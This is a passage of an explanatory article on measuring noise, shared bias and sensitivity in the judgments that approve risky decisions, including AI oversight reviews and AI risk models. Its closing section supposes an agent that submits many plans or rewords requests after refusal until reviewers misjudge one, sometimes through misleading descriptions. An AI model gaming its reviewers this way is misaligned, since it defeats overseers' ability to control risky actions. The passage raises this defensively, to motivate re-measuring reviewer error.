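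Professionals often differ by more. In a *noise audit*, people who do the same job judge identical cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), an audit at an insurance company found a median difference of 55% between the prices that two underwriters set for the same policy, and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts. A median difference of 55% corresponds to a log-normal error of about 0.5 if the percentage is relative to the lower price, or about 0.6 if it is relative to the average of the two. With an error of 0.6 in each judgment about the software update, the decision flips 46% of the time, only slightly more often than before. But the mean risk is 1.54%, and approving loses 0.54.

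Asking people how much they disagree is a poor substitute for an audit. In a survey reported in the book *Noise*, 828 executives said how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

An audit can also show where disagreement comes from. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues analyzed the sentences that 208 federal judges gave in the same 16 made-up cases. Features of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall harshness explained another 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular features, such as whether the crime was fraud or bank robbery. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that the average sentence was seven years and that two judges would probably differ by more than three years.

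*Noise* calls the consistent differences between judges *level noise* and their differing reactions to particular cases *pattern noise*. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives the relation between them:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Pattern noise includes *occasion noise*, which comes from temporary influences such as fatigue. To measure occasion noise separately, a developer has to show the same person the same case twice.

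### Two committees, one set of papers

Oversight judgments usually feed into a yes-or-no decision, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how repeatable such decisions are. In 2014 its organizers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers from 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%), while accepting papers at random would have produced 35% disagreement. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

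Many of these decisions flipped because of small differences in judgment. If a borderline decision counts as agreeing with the neighboring one, disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Agreement among three or four reviewers is therefore weak evidence that another group would reach the same decision.

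Decisions were less repeatable when the committees selected fewer papers. One committee chose 29 papers for the conference's highest honors and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Similarly, one set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Warnings about AI systems are often rare too, so a developer should measure how often two reviewers raise the same warning rather than rely on how often they agree overall.

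AI raters are often more consistent than people, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Their agreement also depends on the case. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), several AI judges scored emotional support, and they agreed most about very good and very bad examples and least about those in the middle. If the cut-off lies in the middle of the scale, average agreement across all cases overstates the judges' reliability near the cut-off.

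### Errors that repetition misses

Comparing repeated judgments measures only random error, because a systematic error is the same each time and cancels out. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers based on the number of references would always agree, but their decisions would still be wrong.

Adding judges therefore reduces only random error. Suppose nine independent people judge each factor of the software update, and their averages again give a risk of 0.9%. The error in each factor falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of a flip falls from 42% to 27%, and the mean risk falls to 0.91%, so approving is the better choice again. But if all nine tend to estimate each factor 5% too low, the most likely value of the risk is 1.04%.

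Several methods can reveal a shared error:

- **Questions with known answers.** If one person's error is 0.3, about 150 such questions are enough to detect a 5% lean (at two standard errors). This works if somebody knows the true probability, for example because the test items come from a simulation. If the developer knows only whether each event happened, it takes about 6,400 events to tell a 20% chance from a 21% chance.
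- **An independent panel of experts.** The panel should have different training, tools and employers from the usual reviewers.
- **Later outcomes.** Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often other researchers cited those papers over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones.
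- **A controlled change.** The developer alters one feature that should make no difference and checks whether the judgment changes.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested whether five AI models that judge recorded speech prefer a clip that is 6 decibels louder than an otherwise identical one. All five chose the louder clip significantly more often than chance, on average 58% of the time. Comparing the judges with one another or with people would not have revealed this preference, because all five shared it and human listeners chose the louder clip 61% of the time. The reward gap test for sycophancy also compares answers that differ in one respect.

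When none of these methods is available, the developer can still ask how large a shared error would have to be to change the outcome. Medical researchers call this *threshold analysis*. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) calculated, for each comparison between treatments in turn, how biased the evidence would have to be to change the recommendation. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) developed faster methods for finding the smallest such bias.

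The next step is to compare the change that would flip the decision with the uncertainty in the estimate. For the software update, the decision flips if the chance of a fault rises from 20% to 22.2%. With a standard error of 0.3 in the natural log of that chance, the 95% range runs from 11% to 36%. This range includes 22.2%, so the decision is not robust.

### Errors that move together

The calculation so far has assumed that errors in different judgments are independent. But if one cautious person judges all three factors, all three estimates will tend to be too high. This is level noise, and its share of the total noise gives the correlation between the same person's errors. That share depends on the people and the task. For the federal judges' prison terms, it was between 38% and 48%, depending on which interactions count as disagreement. For the NeurIPS reviewers of 2014, Cortes and Lawrence's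 estimates imply about 16%.

If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the error in the risk becomes

$$0.3\sqrt{3(1+2\rho)}.$$

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the risk is above 1% | Chance that it is above 5% | Mean risk | Average payoff of approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0.05% | 1.03% | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1.0% | 1.18% | −0.18 |
| 1 | 45% | 2.8% | 1.35% | −0.35 |

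Correlation hardly changes the flip rate, because the threshold is close to the median and the risk exceeds it nearly half the time regardless of the spread. But correlation makes the risk far more likely to be several times the threshold, and those cases do the most harm. A developer who counted only flips would miss nearly all of this effect.

Giving each factor to a different person removes the correlation that comes from one person's habits, but not errors that everyone shares.

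### Which judgment matters most

A common shortcut is to change one judgment at a time and hold the others fixed. Raising any one of the three factors by 5% brings the risk to 0.945%, and raising any two brings it to 0.992%. Only raising all three changes the decision, so someone who checked them one at a time would conclude that 5% errors don't change it. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes this method as needing little computation but unable to detect interactions. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) notes that the method doesn't measure how far an input can change the recommended decision.

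*Global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, each over its own range of error. The best-known version uses *Sobol indices*, which divide up the variance of the result. For a result $f$ and an input $x_i$, *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines the *first-order index* as

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

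The numerator shows how much the average result varies as $x_i$ takes different values. The *total index* also includes the effects that $x_i$ has in combination with other inputs:

$$S_{T,i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid \text{all inputs except } x_i)\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

With independent errors of 0.3, each of the three factors has a first-order index of 30% and a total index of 36%. The indices differ by 6 points because the factors are multiplied, so an error in one changes the result more when the others are large.

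The indices are more useful when people judge some things better than others. In the next table, the reviewer is good at estimating the chance of a fault and bad at estimating the chance of damage. We chose the errors to keep the total error at 0.52, so the flip rate is still 42%.

| Judgment | Error | Risk if the true value is 5% higher | First-order Sobol index | Value of knowing it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
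| The update has a fault | 0.10 | 0.945% | 3% | 0.03 |
| The tests miss it | 0.20 | 0.945% | 13% | 0.07 |
| The fault damages data | 0.47 | 0.945% | 79% | 0.17 |

The Sobol indices show that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the chance of damage, so further work would help most there. Changing each judgment by the same 5% does not reveal this, because it makes all three look equally important.

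Sobol' indices depend on the error ranges assumed for the inputs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which different assumptions about the inputs' distributions changed the order of the indices. The indices also describe the variance of a result, while a reviewer cares whether the decision changes.

### What it is worth to know more

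The last column of the table measures the decision directly. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average payoff of someone who learns the true risk before deciding, minus the payoff of the best choice without that knowledge:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-100p)\big] - \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[1-100p]\big) \approx 0.19 - 0 = 0.19.$$

A reviewer who knew the risk would approve the update only when the risk was below 1%. That happens 58% of the time, and approving in those cases gains 0.33 on average. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to block, which is worth nothing, so knowing the risk is worth 0.58 × 0.33, or about 0.19. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that this figure is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. Investigating the risk is therefore worth at most about a fifth as much as a harmless update.

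The same calculation works for a single judgment. With equal errors of 0.3, learning one factor exactly is worth 0.11, learning two 0.16, and learning all three 0.19. Each additional factor adds less because the first one learned often settles the decision.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) shows how counterintuitive this measure can be. In its example, an engineer chooses between three protective systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The more expensive systems withstand heavier loads, and after allowing for expected damage, the middle one is best. Yet learning the exact strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because that system might turn out to be strong enough. Learning the cost of a failure is worth only €2,000. That cost is very uncertain, but knowing it would rarely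 change the choice.

Their example also shows why the procedure weights flips by cost. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice 37% of the time, compared with 36% for learning the strength of the cheapest system. But learning the load is worth less, only €336,000, because the changes it leads to gain less on average.

Straub and colleagues prove that an input's Sobol index equals its share of the value of perfect information when the decision is a continuous quantity and the loss grows with the square of the error. The two can differ when the decision depends on a cut-off. In the table for the software update, the chance that the tests miss a fault has a Sobol index of 13%, but learning it exactly would provide about a third of the value of perfect information.

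Learning whether this particular update will do harm would be worth 0.99, but that outcome is random, so nobody can know it in advance. The figure of 0.19 covers only uncertainty about how high the risk is, and better tests or better judges can reduce that uncertainty.

### Use in AI risk assessments

AI risk assessments have begun to use parts of this procedure. The most detailed example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how much AI increases the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, where each probability depends on the previous step. If all 14 probabilities were 5% too low, the product would be about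 half its correct value.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. The researchers drew random values from these ranges thousands of times, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert to preserve the correlation between that expert's estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists another method, *copulas*, which join separate distributions with a chosen amount of dependence.

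The researchers also measured how much each of the four main factors contributed to the uncertainty, using an index that compares whole distributions instead of variances. All four contributed about equally, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers replaced the human experts with five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware attack, which both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In places, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed more than tenfold. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, so the spread of their estimates was a poor guide to how wrong they might be.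 The researchers call their results illustrative. The study has no rule for what level of loss is acceptable, so it gives no flip rate.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes representing the causes of an attack as a network of probabilities. Varying the probabilities at the network's starting points would then show which ones most affect whether the risk becomes intolerable.

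*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed AI risk models. It warns that small changes in assumptions can change the result greatly when data are scarce. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Measuring the dependence between inputs is laborious, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs. Nobody can check these models against real AI catastrophes, so the participants suggested sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. They also favored building several models with different assumptions, since a conclusion that holds in all of them is less likely to depend on one questionable choice.

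The simplest use of a sensitivity estimate is to set a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI companies often leave out the margins for uncertainty that regulatory documents require. For the software update, the reviewer can calculate how low the judged risk must be before approving:

| Reviewer's aim | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
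|---|---|---|
| Approving is worth more than blocking on average | 0.87% | 0.76% |
| At most a 5% chance that the true risk is above 1% | 0.43% | 0.30% |

### Missing judgments and shifting errors

A simulation can vary only the judgments written into the model. If the update also had a 0.2% chance of doing harm in a way nobody listed, the total risk would be about 1.1% even if the three original judgments were perfect. Jackson and colleagues say many current estimates of AI risk may be lower limits for this reason. That makes them more useful for comparing precautions than for showing that a system is safe.

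A model can also treat a human estimate as exact, as the software example does with the loss of 99. Giving that loss an independent log-normal error of 0.3 changes the average payoff of approving from −0.03 to −0.08.

Reviewers' errors can change after deployment, because an AI system that benefits from approval has a reason to find the cases that people misjudge. Suppose an agent's plans all have a true risk of 2%, and reviewers judge each one with an independent error of 0.52. A single plan has a 9% chance of being judged to have a risk below 1%. If the agent submits ten plans and needs approval for only one, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. With a hundred plans, the chance is over 99.9%, and the lowest risk estimate is typically about 0.5%. An agent that is allowed to keep rewording a request after a refusal has the same advantage.

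A second reviewer who sees only the selected plan, and not the earlier scores, would again have a 9% chance of approving it. But if the plan passed because its description was misleading, the same description may also mislead the second reviewer. A developer therefore has to measure reviewers' errors again on the plans that the trained agent submits, including a sample of those that reviewers approved. The developer also has to repeat this whenever the agent or its training changes.
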